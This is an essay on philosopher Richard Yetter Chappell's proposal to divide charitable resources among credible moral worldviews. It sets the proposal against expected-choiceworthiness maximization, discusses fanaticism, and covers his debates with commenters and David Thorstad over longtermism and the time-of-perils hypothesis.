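# Richard Yetter Chappell on moral uncertainty and acting under normative disagreement

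## The problem of moral uncertainty and the main rules for handling it

Richard Yetter Chappell is a philosopher at the University of Miami and a utilitarian, meaning he thinks people ought to do whatever most improves overall well-being. He co-wrote an open-access textbook on utilitarianism and writes the newsletter Good Thoughts (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, *Our Purpose*). In blog and forum posts since 2024, he has argued that fallible people who are unsure which moral theory is true should divide their resources among the credible ones.

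The problem behind that advice is moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral theory or claim is true, rather than being unsure about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the case of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all of this and still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. More facts about bed nets won't settle that, and she has to do something with the £20 in the meantime.

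Some philosophers deny that Alice's moral doubts bear on what she ought to do. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, calls them Excluders, because they count uncertainty about the facts but exclude uncertainty about morality. Elizabeth Harman worries that if moral beliefs fixed what people ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing. Brian Weatherson objects that a person who acts on moral probabilities cares about rightness as such, when they should care about the things that make acts right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, many others in the debate find the Excluders' denial hard to accept. People can't easily find out what the true principles are, and they need some way to choose with the beliefs they have. The rest of this section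 assumes this need and is about which rule they should use.

### Two rules and a donor with $100

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever moral theory one finds most credible. It is easy to apply and does not require comparing values across theories.

The rule's answer, though, depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism. If the utilitarian share splits evenly among ten slightly different versions, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite. This person would then have to act in a way they are 90% sure is wrong. Following the rule can also lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation, according to every theory they take seriously, than another series they could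 have made. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, gave it up in 2022 for this reason.

My Favourite Theory also takes no notice of how much is at stake. Someone who is 51% sure that a tasty meal is harmless and 49% sure that it is an atrocity would go ahead and eat. The second rule is meant to fix this. It tells people to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a given theory favours an option, all its reasons considered. For each option A, one takes its choiceworthiness on each theory, multiplies by one's credence in that theory (a degree of belief from 0 to 1), and adds up the results:

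EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The best option has the highest total. This rule applies the standard method for decisions under factual uncertainty to morality, and much of its appeal comes from that parallel. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares it to wearing a seatbelt. A crash is unlikely, but people buckle up because it would matter so much more than the discomfort. MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule as their default, and use other methods for theories that lack the numbers it needs.

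Suppose a donor has $100 and takes three worldviews seriously. A worldview is a broad set of moral and empirical assumptions that supports a set of priorities. For simplicity, each worldview implies that only its own cause has value, and the hundredth dollar does as much good as the first.

| Worldview | Credence | Value per dollar | Expected value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable human welfare | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
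| Animals | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| The long-run future | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the donor gives the whole $100 to human welfare. A donor who maximizes expected choiceworthiness instead gives all of it to the long-run future, despite being 90% confident that the money does no good there. This donor does not split the money, because the same comparison applies to every dollar.

If the donor becomes much more sceptical about the long-run future, that credence might fall to 0.01, with the rest split two to one between the other worldviews (0.66 and 0.33). The expected values per dollar would then be 0.66, 3.3 and 10, so a donor maximizing expected value would still give everything to the long-run future.

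### Swamping and fanaticism

This is swamping, where one theory determines the choice because its stakes are so much higher, even though the donor has little credence in it. Makins describes swamping and sensitivity to stakes as two aspects of the same thing. I think the example supports this, since the same multiplication that leads someone to wear a seatbelt also leads the donor to give to the long-run future.

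If the remaining credence is still split two to one, the money goes to animals instead of the long-run future only when the donor's credence in the long-run worldview falls below about one in 300. This threshold depends on the stakes, and would drop to about one in 300,000 if the long-run worldview valued a dollar at a million instead of a thousand.

At that point swamping has turned into fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of huge stakes dominate a decision. These can be probabilities of factual claims as well as of moral theories. In Pascal's Mugging, the standard factual case, a stranger promises someone an astronomical reward in return for their wallet. A person who maximizes expected value has to hand it over as long as the promise has some chance of being kept and the reward is big enough. Swamping at a credence of 0.1 can be reasonable, since a one-in-ten chance of a moral disaster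 is a decent reason to change plans. But the formula has no cutoff between a reasonable concern for stakes and fanaticism.

Swamping requires only large finite stakes, but infinite stakes cause a different problem. If an option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined, so the rule gives no answer.

### Whether the theories share a scale

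The table puts 1, 10 and 1,000 in one column, which tacitly assumes that the three worldviews measure value in the same unit.

Makins gives two reasons for doubting that they do. The first is that theories can differ about what moral value is, so there may be no fact about how their units compare. The second applies even when theories agree about what moral value is. A theory's judgments, like temperatures, can be represented on different scales, and changing the scale doesn't change what the theory implies about its own options. Dividing all the long-run numbers by 1,000 leaves that worldview's ranking of uses of the money unchanged, but it lowers the worldview's expected value per dollar from 100 to 0.1, so the donor's money goes to animals. If the animal numbers are also divided by ten, the money goes to human welfare instead.

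Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, ran into this problem when it considered how to weigh chickens against people while unsure whether chickens matter. Suppose the value of improving a human life is fixed, and improving a chicken's life is worth either 1% of that or nothing. Then a modest credence in the 1% view is enough to make chicken welfare look like the better use of money, because campaigns can reach so many chickens per dollar. Suppose instead that the value of improving a chicken's life is fixed, and improving a human life is worth either 100 times as much or astronomically more. Then a modest credence in the "astronomically more" view is enough to make helping people look better. The doubts are the same in both cases, but the choice of unit changes the conclusion.

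Some defenders of the formula, including MacAskill and colleagues, propose a universal scale, a single measure of choiceworthiness that exists independently of any particular theory. Others compare theories using something they both value. If two theories value welfare and only one also values beauty, a unit of welfare can serve as the common measure. This works for similar theories, but it doesn't help the $100 donor, because the three worldviews value nothing in common. Some moral codes don't include quantities at all. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which contain no measure of how much worse it is to covet than to forget the Sabbath.

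### Baker on the repairs

Even if the theories share a scale, the formula may still lead to fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is a general problem about uncertainty, and that whatever solves it for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) tests this reply against the main proposed solutions.

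The first is to put a ceiling on value, so that no theory's stakes can be astronomical. Baker replies that some credible theories have no ceiling. On total utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds the same value however many already exist. If a person rejects that theory but still gives it some credence, it stays in the calculation and can outweigh the rest.

Baker finds risk aversion more promising. This approach leaves the theories unchanged but adjusts their scores using a curve that flattens out, so that going from large stakes to enormous stakes adds almost nothing. In Baker's example, someone is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory and 0.001% confident in a fanatical one. The moderate theory gives two options scores of 10 and 5, while the fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. Under the plain formula, which weights each score by the person's confidence in the theory,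 the second option wins by about 15 to 10. With a curve that levels off at 100, the first wins by about 10 to 5, as most people would want.

But the same curve also flattens differences that ought to count. Suppose one theory has a credence of 0.49 and puts 100,000 at stake, while another has a credence of 0.51 and puts 10,000 at stake. Both stakes are at the curve's ceiling, so the second theory wins on its slightly higher credence, even though the first has ten times as much at stake. Baker adds that a person who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether risk aversion is the right attitude to moral value, and that doubt can let the fanatical theory dominate again. This second objection seems weaker than the first, since Baker concedes that a defender could hold that there is one correct decision theory and no further rule for people who are unsure what it is.

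Another repair, normalization, drops the shared scale and rescales the theories so that those with equal credence get equal influence. Baker's counterexample pairs Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the affluent owe the poor with Dudeism, a joke religion drawn from the film *The Big Lebowski*, which recommends taking it easy. Someone torn evenly between them should surely lean towards helping the poor, because much more is at stake if Singer is right, but normalization rules this out by giving both views equal influence. In the $100 example, it would make the three worldviews' numbers equal, so credence would decide and the donor would again give everything to human welfare.

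Baker concludes that borrowing a solution from decision theory is "open to serious doubt", that normalization fails, and that the formula therefore looks significantly less plausible than its non-fanatical rivals. Baker says this is not a refutation. The argument also leaves out the rivals' drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach is either reckless about small chances, too timid about them, or inconsistent from one choice to the next. If this also holds for moral uncertainty, every rule has some unwelcome consequence.

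### Dividing influence among theories

The third rule gives each theory a share of influence that matches one's credence in it, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Newberry and Ord develop a version called the moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. One imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, and one does what they decide.

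Newberry and Ord have the delegates expect a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. That gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities. The actual decision then goes to the option with the most votes, so that a fringe proposal doesn't win by luck. (Since the delegates are imaginary, one can stipulate that they never find out.)

Newberry and Ord give the example of a diner, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of the 100 delegates in her moral parliament, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about vertebrates, 10 care about all animals, including clams, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, she would order the pie, which she would enjoy most. But 60 delegates firmly oppose the pie and 10 firmly oppose the clams, while nobody much minds the curry.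 Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, though they admit the example isn't detailed enough for a formal verdict.

The parliament can choose inconsistently, in the way one would expect from Beckstead's result. With three equal parties, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so the choice depends on which pair comes up. Making all of life's decisions in one sitting would remove the problem, but nobody could do that.

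Philanthropists reached a similar idea by a more practical route. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), introduced the term in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) to explain why the organization was funding global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes at the same time. Its policy was to put significant resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

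One of Karnofsky's arguments relies only on expected value. Suppose that ten times the money in a cause does only twice the good, and that one worldview out of ten is five times as good as each of the others. Putting all ten shares of money into the best one yields 10 units of good, while putting one share into each yields 14. As Karnofsky notes, this works only when the worldviews are fairly close in expected value. It would not help the $100 donor, for whom the long-run future is ahead by a factor of more than thirty. Another argument treats the worldviews as people with different values who negotiate before they know which of them will control the money. Each might agree that whoever gets the money will fund the others' best causes too. If returns diminish as before, Karnofsky estimates that this rule would leave the rich party worse off by at most half and the others far better off.

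Open Philanthropy later described dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants, and expected at least half of it to go to buckets focused on the long-term future. *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the organisation's policy, is based mainly on the claim that worldviews often have no common scale. The organisation generally allocates money by how credible each worldview seems overall, and accepts that this will not maximize impact by any single standard.

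## Chappell's case for dividing resources among worldviews

Chappell states this view most fully in a forum post from June 2026. The post takes up a metaphor from Ajeya Cotra, who five years earlier had compared the reasoning of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, to a "train to crazy town". An early stop is giving to the global poor instead of the local homeless, which many people accept as an improvement. Later stops include concern for shrimp and digital minds, and speculative work on AI safety. In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that animals either don't matter at all or matter so much that they swamp every other concern, and he declined to follow the argument any further for the sake of his sanity. Chappell thinks that was a good response and wants to give it a principled basis.

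### From credences to shares

Chappell proposes that a person first judge which worldviews are credible. He has no algorithm for this and calls it a judgment call, though one that must be responsive to evidence and argument. Each credible worldview then gets a subagent, a notional or real delegate who spends money according to that worldview. One subagent might focus on helping shrimp, another on the long-term future, and a third on the most reliable ways to improve human welfare today. The person divides resources among the subagents in rough proportion to the credibility of their worldviews, and adjusts the shares as that credibility changes.

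The donor with $100 has roughly the same three worldviews, so $60 goes to human welfare, $30 to animals and $10 to the long-run future. If the long-run worldview is mistaken, the donor has wasted $10, whereas a donor who maximized expected choiceworthiness would have wasted all $100.

The two donors also respond differently to changes in credence. If their credence in the long-run worldview falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the dividing donor cuts that worldview's share from $10 to $1, while the maximizing donor still gives it everything.

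On the numbers in the earlier table, though, the $60/$30/$10 split has an expected value of 1,126 (36 from human welfare, 90 from animals and 1,000 from the long-run future), while giving everything to the long-run future has an expected value of 10,000. A donor who fully trusts the table therefore gives up almost nine-tenths of the expected value by dividing, so Chappell needs reasons not to trust it.

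### Why fallible people shouldn't maximize

Chappell grants that maximizing may suit ideal agents but thinks it is too risky for everyone else. People often can't find the flaw in a plausible chain of reasoning, and anyone who accepted every argument they couldn't refute would be easily manipulated by cleverer people. Dismissing strange conclusions out of hand is dangerous too, since people with conventional views have accepted slavery and factory farming. Under proportional shares, a strange but credible worldview gets some of the resources but never all of them.

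The split has a higher expected value than giving everything to the long-run future only if a dollar spent there is really worth less than 1.4 in expectation, which would make the table's estimate of 100 about 70 times too high. Errors of that size are quite possible in guesses about the far future, but a maximizer can allow for them. If nine out of ten such estimates are worthless, the expected value falls from 100 to 10 per dollar, and giving everything to the long-run future is still the better choice. Ordinary doubt about the numbers is therefore not enough to support Chappell's case. He also needs the stronger claim that people can't be relied on to make the correction, and he writes that even if expected-value reasoning is objectively ideal, "we can't trust human brains to do it right."

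Chappell gives two other reasons, both about what rough calculations can miss. Additional money for one cause probably does less good as its funding grows, so a correct calculation might itself favour some diversification. Gut intuitions may also hold information that is hard to put into a model. Chappell admits that he may be partly motivated by unwillingness to follow an argument to a conclusion that seems too crazy, but he thinks the point about intuitions gives even that some justification.

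The $60/$30/$10 split would not rank first under any single worldview. Chappell accepts this and concludes that the role of moral theories is to guide the subagents. No theory directly guides the person, who decides how much each subagent gets. He still thinks the compromise can be the best policy overall once people account for doubts about their own reasoning.

Chappell has long written about the gap between theory and practice. In February 2022, he argued on the blog Philosophy, et cetera that constant calculation is not a utilitarian's best decision procedure. His *2022 in review* (2022) lists further posts on the subject, including one on why stipulated thought experiments are a poor guide to real life, where uncertainty is unavoidable. Those posts are about how to apply utilitarianism, and the 2026 proposal extends the same caution to choosing among worldviews.

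### When one donor may go all in

Chappell is mainly concerned with how society as a whole spends its resources. He doesn't want to discourage a donor who puts everything into one neglected cause, such as shrimp welfare, because that donor can help balance society's spending by funding what others overlook.

Suppose other people have given $10,000, of which $9,800 went to human welfare, $190 to animals and $10 to the long-run future. A donor who wants society's money to follow the 60/30/10 split will find animals about $2,800 short and the long-run future about $1,000 short. The long-run future has about 1% of its target, so it is the most neglected of the three. The donor can reasonably give it the whole $100, just as the maximizing donor does.

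A commenter on the post suggested that this may apply to large funders too. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, but that was only about 0.001% of gross world product. If even a funder of this size need not divide its money, hardly anyone does, and the proposal becomes mainly a view about how society's total spending should be divided. But the comparison with gross world product probably overstates the point. The more relevant comparison is with the money a particular cause already has, and one large funder can make a big difference in a small field.

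### How to tell worldviews apart

The results also depend on where one draws the lines between worldviews. Splitting a worldview into several versions does no harm in itself, because ten versions of utilitarianism with 9% each still control 90% of the money. But merging worldviews can greatly change the results. If one subagent handled both human welfare and animals, it would have $90 and would expect each dollar to do five times as much good for animals as for humans. If it maximized expected value within its share, it would spend all $90 on animals, and human welfare would get nothing instead of $60.

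A similar worry led Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, to propose a new way of dividing worldviews. He took Open Philanthropy to be working with three: near-term concern for humans only, near-term concern that includes animals, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The choice among them seems to depend on whether only humans matter and whether only present beings matter. Chappell doesn't find either question especially uncertain. He thinks global health charities deserve support, but not because other animals or future people count for nothing, so he looked for a better reason to support them.

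His replacement has three "buckets":

| Worldview | Main cause | Who would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure suffering reduction | Animal welfare | People who doubt long-shots and also doubt that improving human lives has large knock-on benefits |
| Reliable global capacity growth | Global health and development | People who distrust speculative estimates but expect healthier, more productive people to improve the future |
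| High-impact long-shots | Reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) | People with more confidence in explicit estimates of expected value |

Chappell thinks the questions that divide these worldviews are largely empirical. People in all three groups can agree that suffering is bad and that future people count. They disagree about how well anyone can predict the effects of trying to shape the far future, and about how much an extra healthy worker contributes to later generations.

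Under the new division, elder care and end-of-life care compete with animal welfare as ways of reducing suffering, because they help people without adding much to humanity's future capacity. Treating depression may belong with capacity growth, because depression is so disabling. The commenter David T objected that the list leaves out the main reason many people fund global health, which is that they value saving human lives for its own sake. Chappell replied that he saw no principled basis for separating the value of saving a life from the welfare the person goes on to enjoy.

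In 2026 a reader asked how many subagents a person with limited attention should have. Chappell suggested adding one only where different kinds of values are in tension in principle, and gave the same three buckets as an example. Causes within a bucket would compete with each other. He said he would consider a fourth bucket if, for instance, reducing human suffering and reducing animal suffering turned out to be meaningfully different goals.

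### Shah's objection

Chappell presented the new buckets as radical in theory but conservative in practice. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. Shah argued that a funder aiming at global capacity would choose whom to help by their future ability to contribute, and would probably stop helping people in extreme poverty. It would either stop focusing on infant mortality or start trying to raise fertility, depending on whether it wanted a larger population. It would also spend more on education than the usual measures of health and income suggest.

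Chappell replied that the cost of saving a life probably varies more between countries than people's predictable contributions do, so it can still be best to work where lives are cheapest to save. He argued that preventing infant deaths is an extremely cheap way to increase human capacity, and he knew of no proven, cheap way to raise fertility. He recalled that the charity evaluator GiveWell had looked into education early on and had given up only because it couldn't find promising programmes. He accepted that some global health portfolios would have to change, but thought the change small compared with moving all the money to animals.

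Shah replied that he had called the proposal unconservative, not bad, and that it would be more accurately described as stopping global health work and doing capacity work instead. That October, he added that raising fertility is probably cheaper than reducing infant mortality, because so little effort has gone into it.

Shah seems to be right about how to describe the change. As another commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out, it would be a lucky coincidence if charities chosen for saving lives cheaply were also the best at building capacity. But Chappell had said that he cared less about whether the change was conservative than whether it was justified, and he told another reader that if he was wrong about the facts, the money should go elsewhere. His position is consistent, but it means that his argument supports funding global health charities only as long as they turn out to be good at building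 capacity.

Chappell's second defence was that when theory and common sense conflict, sound principles that nobody has yet identified may support common sense. Ben Millwood replied that common sense deserves this trust only when something has kept it accurate. Traditional methods of preparing manioc remove cyanide even though the people using them can't test for it, presumably because bad methods had bad results. Millwood could think of no comparable feedback for choices about charity. This objection also weakens the 2026 appeal to intuition, since donors rarely learn what their money did for shrimp or for people centuries from now.

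### If the questions are empirical, why not average?

Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, asked why a donor needs buckets if the disagreements are largely empirical. If everyone measures impact in the same terms, the donor can assign a probability to each way of estimating it and take the weighted average, as with any other uncertainty about the facts. St. Jules thought it made more sense to divide worldviews by their attitudes to risk or their moral commitments.

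This objection removes a justification that Coefficient Giving relies on, that worldviews often have no common scale, because Chappell's three buckets seem to have one, or nearly so. Chappell also averages in this way himself in comments on extinction risk, where he argues that one should consider many models of the future together, and that giving 99% probability to low-stakes models doesn't show that the expected stakes are low. It is hard to say why a donor should average over models of the future but divide money among worldviews when the worldviews differ mainly over which models to trust.

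Chappell's best reply would be that averaging can show that a cause deserves serious attention, while dividing resources among worldviews limits the damage if the averaging has gone wrong. This reply again depends on human fallibility, and it would apply even if every worldview used the same scale.

### Diminishing returns

The commenter who brought up Coefficient Giving's budget also questioned whether shares are needed for diversification. Maximizing leads to diversification anyway, because a cause becomes less cost-effective as it receives more money. Once the best option is no better than the second best, a maximizer starts funding both. The commenter suggested that modelling this effect carefully might give a more principled spread than worldview diversification does.

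The $100 example shows how far this goes. Suppose that the $100 is all the money the three causes will get, and that value rises with the logarithm of spending, so that doubling the money in a cause halves the value of the next dollar. A maximizer moves money around until the next dollar has the same expected value everywhere:

c₁v₁ / x₁ = c₂v₂ / x₂ = c₃v₃ / x₃

Here c is the credence in each worldview, v is its value per dollar in the original table, and x is the amount its cause receives. The amounts must therefore be in the ratio 0.6 to 3 to 100. Human welfare gets about 0.6% of the money, animals get 2.9%, and the long-run future gets 96.5%. All three causes receive something, but the long-run future still comes close to swamping the other two.

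Steeper curves help human welfare only up to a point. If doubling the money in a cause cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, the shares are about 6%, 14% and 80%. Even steeper curves push the three causes towards equal shares, so human welfare never gets more than a third. A maximizer with logarithmic returns would choose the proportional split, which gives human welfare 60%, only if it ignored the differences in stakes and treated all three worldviews as having the same value per dollar.

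Another commenter replied that almost all donors in effective altruism give too little to affect returns noticeably. For them, maximizing means giving everything to one cause. Diminishing returns can therefore support some diversification by society or by very large funders, but they don't support Chappell's proportions.

### Shares that ignore stakes

Chappell says in a footnote that, for simplicity, he allocates by credibility alone. He isn't sure there is a good way to take stakes into account without bringing swamping back, and he calls the arbitrariness of the procedure "a real cost of this approach."

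The drawback is that the long-run worldview's share would be $10 whether a dollar was worth two, a thousand or a million by its standards. A donor who started out worried about neglecting moral disasters might reasonably want the size of the disaster to make some difference.

Other philosophers have defended proportional shares more formally. In the 2022 working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd imagines an investment banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Lloyd models the theories as property owners who start with 60% and 40% of the money and can trade with each other. Here neither would gain from trading, so the banker should split the donations 60/40. If the banker's credences later change, so do the shares, and old bargains lose force to the extent that the banker has stopped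 believing in the theories that made them.

Trade matters because separate spending can be wasteful. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is evenly torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. If each theory's representative spends half her savings, one funds fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects cancel out. On both theories, funding malaria nets is better than doing nothing, so the representatives would do better to agree to spend everything on nets. Chappell's post doesn't describe such bargaining, but his proposal could easily include it.

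Trade also lets a theory gain influence over the choices that matter most to it by giving up influence elsewhere. In one of Lloyd's examples, two equally credible theories each control half of two successive budgets, and one budget matters much more to each theory than the other. If they spend separately, each gets 750 units of value by its own measure. If each gives up its half of the budget that matters less to it, both get 1,100. This partly answers Chappell's footnote, because it takes stakes into account without letting one theory take over. But it only takes into account how a theory's stakes in one choice compare with its stakes in others, so a theory still can't get a bigger share overall because it assigns higher stakes to everything.

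Lloyd considers the objection that this is implausible. Suppose someone moves all their credence from one theory to another that is identical except that everything matters a hundred times as much. This shift changes nothing on Lloyd's approach but a great deal on the maximizing approach. Lloyd replies that comparisons of stakes between theories are meaningless, so there is no hundredfold difference to ignore.

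To support this, Lloyd borrows an example in which the world's population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the change matters 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view. Rescaling to avoid that result makes the average view dominate in other cases. The example is persuasive for those two theories, but it doesn't rule out comparing other theories.

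Chappell can't easily borrow this reply. If stakes were never comparable, even an ideal agent couldn't maximize expected choiceworthiness across theories, yet Chappell allows that this may be the right method for such an agent. His buckets also differ mainly over empirical questions, and Lloyd defends proportional shares only for moral uncertainty. Lloyd regards it as a bias that investors often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered. Given four bond funds and one stock fund, many put four-fifths of their money in bonds, and when the numbers are reversed, many put four-fifths in stocks. To defend proportional shares for largely empirical disagreements, Chappell has to show that people do better by following a crude rule of this kind than by trying to calculate the best allocation.

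## How small chances of very high stakes support longtermism and work on AI risk

Chappell's shares don't depend on stakes, but his case for caring about the long-run future does. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that one credible model with enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if much more likely models imply that little is at stake.

Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model of the future on which a project is worth 1, and gives the remaining 1% to a model on which it is worth 1,000,000. The project's expected value is then:

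0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000

Doubling the project's value on the likelier model adds only about 1 to the total. If credence in the unlikely model drops to 0.1%, the total is still about 1,000. The unlikely model contributes most of the total unless its probability is below about one in a million.

These are models of how the future will go, so the uncertainty is about facts, not about which moral theory is true. Both models can use the same unit of value, so averaging them is less contentious than averaging utilitarianism with the Ten Commandments.

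Chappell allows one exception, when another possibility cancels out the high stakes. If a third model also has a probability of 1% and implies that the project does 1,000,000 units of harm, the expected value falls to about 1. A commenter pointed out that the harm needn't come from a single model, because many moderate harms could add up to the same amount. Chappell answered that people would ideally model every possibility, but that finite creatures need heuristics. His rule therefore gives people a reason to examine unlikely models closely, but they still have to look for ways a project could backfire.

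### The time of perils

Chappell's main target is an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. An extra century is valuable, but it is far shorter than the vast future longtermists have in mind.

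Longtermists can avoid this result by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in 100,000 in every later century. Humanity can then expect about 80,000 more centuries, and removing this century's risk adds 20,000. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false, and concludes that pessimism about existential risk may be a reason to doubt that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

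Chappell replies that the time of perils hypothesis can't be dismissed just because it is "probably false". With 1% credence in it and 99% in constant risk, removing this century's risk adds about 200 centuries in expectation. On these numbers, the hypothesis's probability would have to be below about one in 20,000 for it to contribute less than the one century that Thorstad's model already allows.

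Chappell's earlier post *X-Risk Agnosticism* describes two ways the risk could fall that far. Humanity might spread so widely through space that no disaster could reach every settlement in time. Or safely aligned AI might improve people's defences more than their means of destruction, for example by detecting threats that human police would miss. Chappell calls both speculative. His best guess is that the risk per century is already so low that humanity will survive without either development, but he doesn't want to rely on that one model.

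Chappell applies the same reasoning to other ways of improving the far future. Tyler Cowen argues for economic growth as a longtermist cause, on the assumption that growth will compound for a very long time. Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney are unconvinced. Chappell agrees that their doubts are reasonable, but thinks what matters is whether Cowen's model deserves some credence. This reasoning therefore supports many projects besides preventing extinction, each of which relies on a model that most people would consider probably false.

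### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad replied in December 2025 that Chappell was using a "nontrivial probability gambit", giving a doubtful claim enough probability to matter without offering substantial new evidence for it. He pointed out that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, on which all future people will be kept in restraints and made to hear Christmas carols without end. That would be terrible, but Thorstad would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

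Thorstad also argued that the time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims. In the versions behind the largest estimates, existential risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He thinks it far from obvious that all these claims together deserve a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

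Even if the gambit works once, Thorstad thinks longtermists can't keep using it. Someone who settles for a 1% chance of being right about each of four things (the time of perils, the size of the future population, the right decision theory and the strength of competing duties) divides the expected value by 100 million. Eight independent concessions of this size leave a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is less than the 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ threshold at which the philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore a possibility.

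In the comments, Chappell said that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was an illustration, and the post was about what he now calls the "best model fallacy", which means picking the most likely model and calculating expected value from it alone. He wasn't trying to persuade people who think the time of perils has a negligible probability. He objected that Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive" in his paper without making clear that the important question was whether its probability was negligible. Thorstad answered that academic readers already know how uncertainty works, and that he prefers to let them choose their own probabilities.

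Another commenter, David Mathers, reread the paper and agreed that it didn't make Chappell's point explicitly, though he doubted that Thorstad had failed to understand it. Mathers also thought the carols were a poor comparison, because people generally want humanity to survive and may work to keep the risk low for a very long time, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

Chappell is right that a hypothesis can dominate the expected value even if it is probably false. But this doesn't establish longtermism, because the result depends on how improbable the hypothesis is. In the example above, the time-of-perils hypothesis is decisive at a credence of 1% but almost irrelevant at 10⁻⁵. Chappell thinks the probability is well above negligible and cites an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, but says he has nothing distinctive to add.

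### Whether a long future requires overconfidence

A commenter called tobycrisford argued that the charge of overconfidence can also be made against people who give the time of perils a probability of 10%. Their estimate sounds reasonable, whereas 10⁻²⁰ sounds wildly overconfident, but they must also think that extinction is extremely unlikely in each of a great many later centuries.

Chappell suggested that the risk might be one in 1,000 in the 50th century and halve every century after that. The commenter replied that the risk in the 100th century would then be about 10⁻¹⁸, and that it seems overconfident to put the risk that low.

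Then tobycrisford noticed that the risk doesn't have to fall nearly so fast. Suppose it is 1/N in century N, starting with the second century. The chance of surviving N centuries is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

The expected number of centuries is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. A risk of 1/N never looks absurdly small for a civilization that has already lasted N centuries. tobycrisford therefore withdrew the objection, but still had separate doubts about letting small chances of high stakes drive decisions.

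But the sum grows very slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million centuries. A risk of exactly 1/N therefore doesn't produce an enormous future on that timescale unless later centuries are worth much more than earlier ones. If the risk is a tenth as large, the expected number of centuries out of the first million rises to about 290,000. The risk would then be one in 500 in the 50th century and one in 10 million in the millionth. Expecting risks that low doesn't seem absurdly confident either, so the commenter was right to withdraw the objection, but a vast future needs a risk somewhat below 1/N.

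### Who decides what is credible

If one credible model is enough, people need a way to tell which models are credible. Pascal's mugger also describes a possibility with enormous stakes, and Chappell dismisses it by giving the mugger's promise a vanishingly low probability. He accepts that people may do the same with longtermist scenarios if they sincerely think the evidence warrants it, but he finds those scenarios far more credible than the mugger's promise.

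One commenter wanted to treat existential risk and muggers alike. The commenter thought people often guess how much weight a model deserves without considering how extreme its implications are, which could lead to huge mistakes. Suppose seven-year-olds are asked whether gravity varies with distance to the power of −2, −20 or −200. If 60% choose −2, which is correct, and the others split evenly, the average answer is −45.2, which is useless. Chappell replied that he broadly took the commenter's approach to muggers himself, and that he had little to add for anyone who didn't find existential risk more credible than he found muggers.

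In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan offer a way to dismiss the mugger that relies less on judging what is credible. They propose that people can discount a tiny chance of a great reward when there are many other, symmetric possibilities. This is like Chappell's exception for stakes that cancel. Their proposal would defeat the time of perils argument only if preventing extinction were about as likely to have a terrible long-run result as a wonderful one, and Chappell doesn't find that credible.

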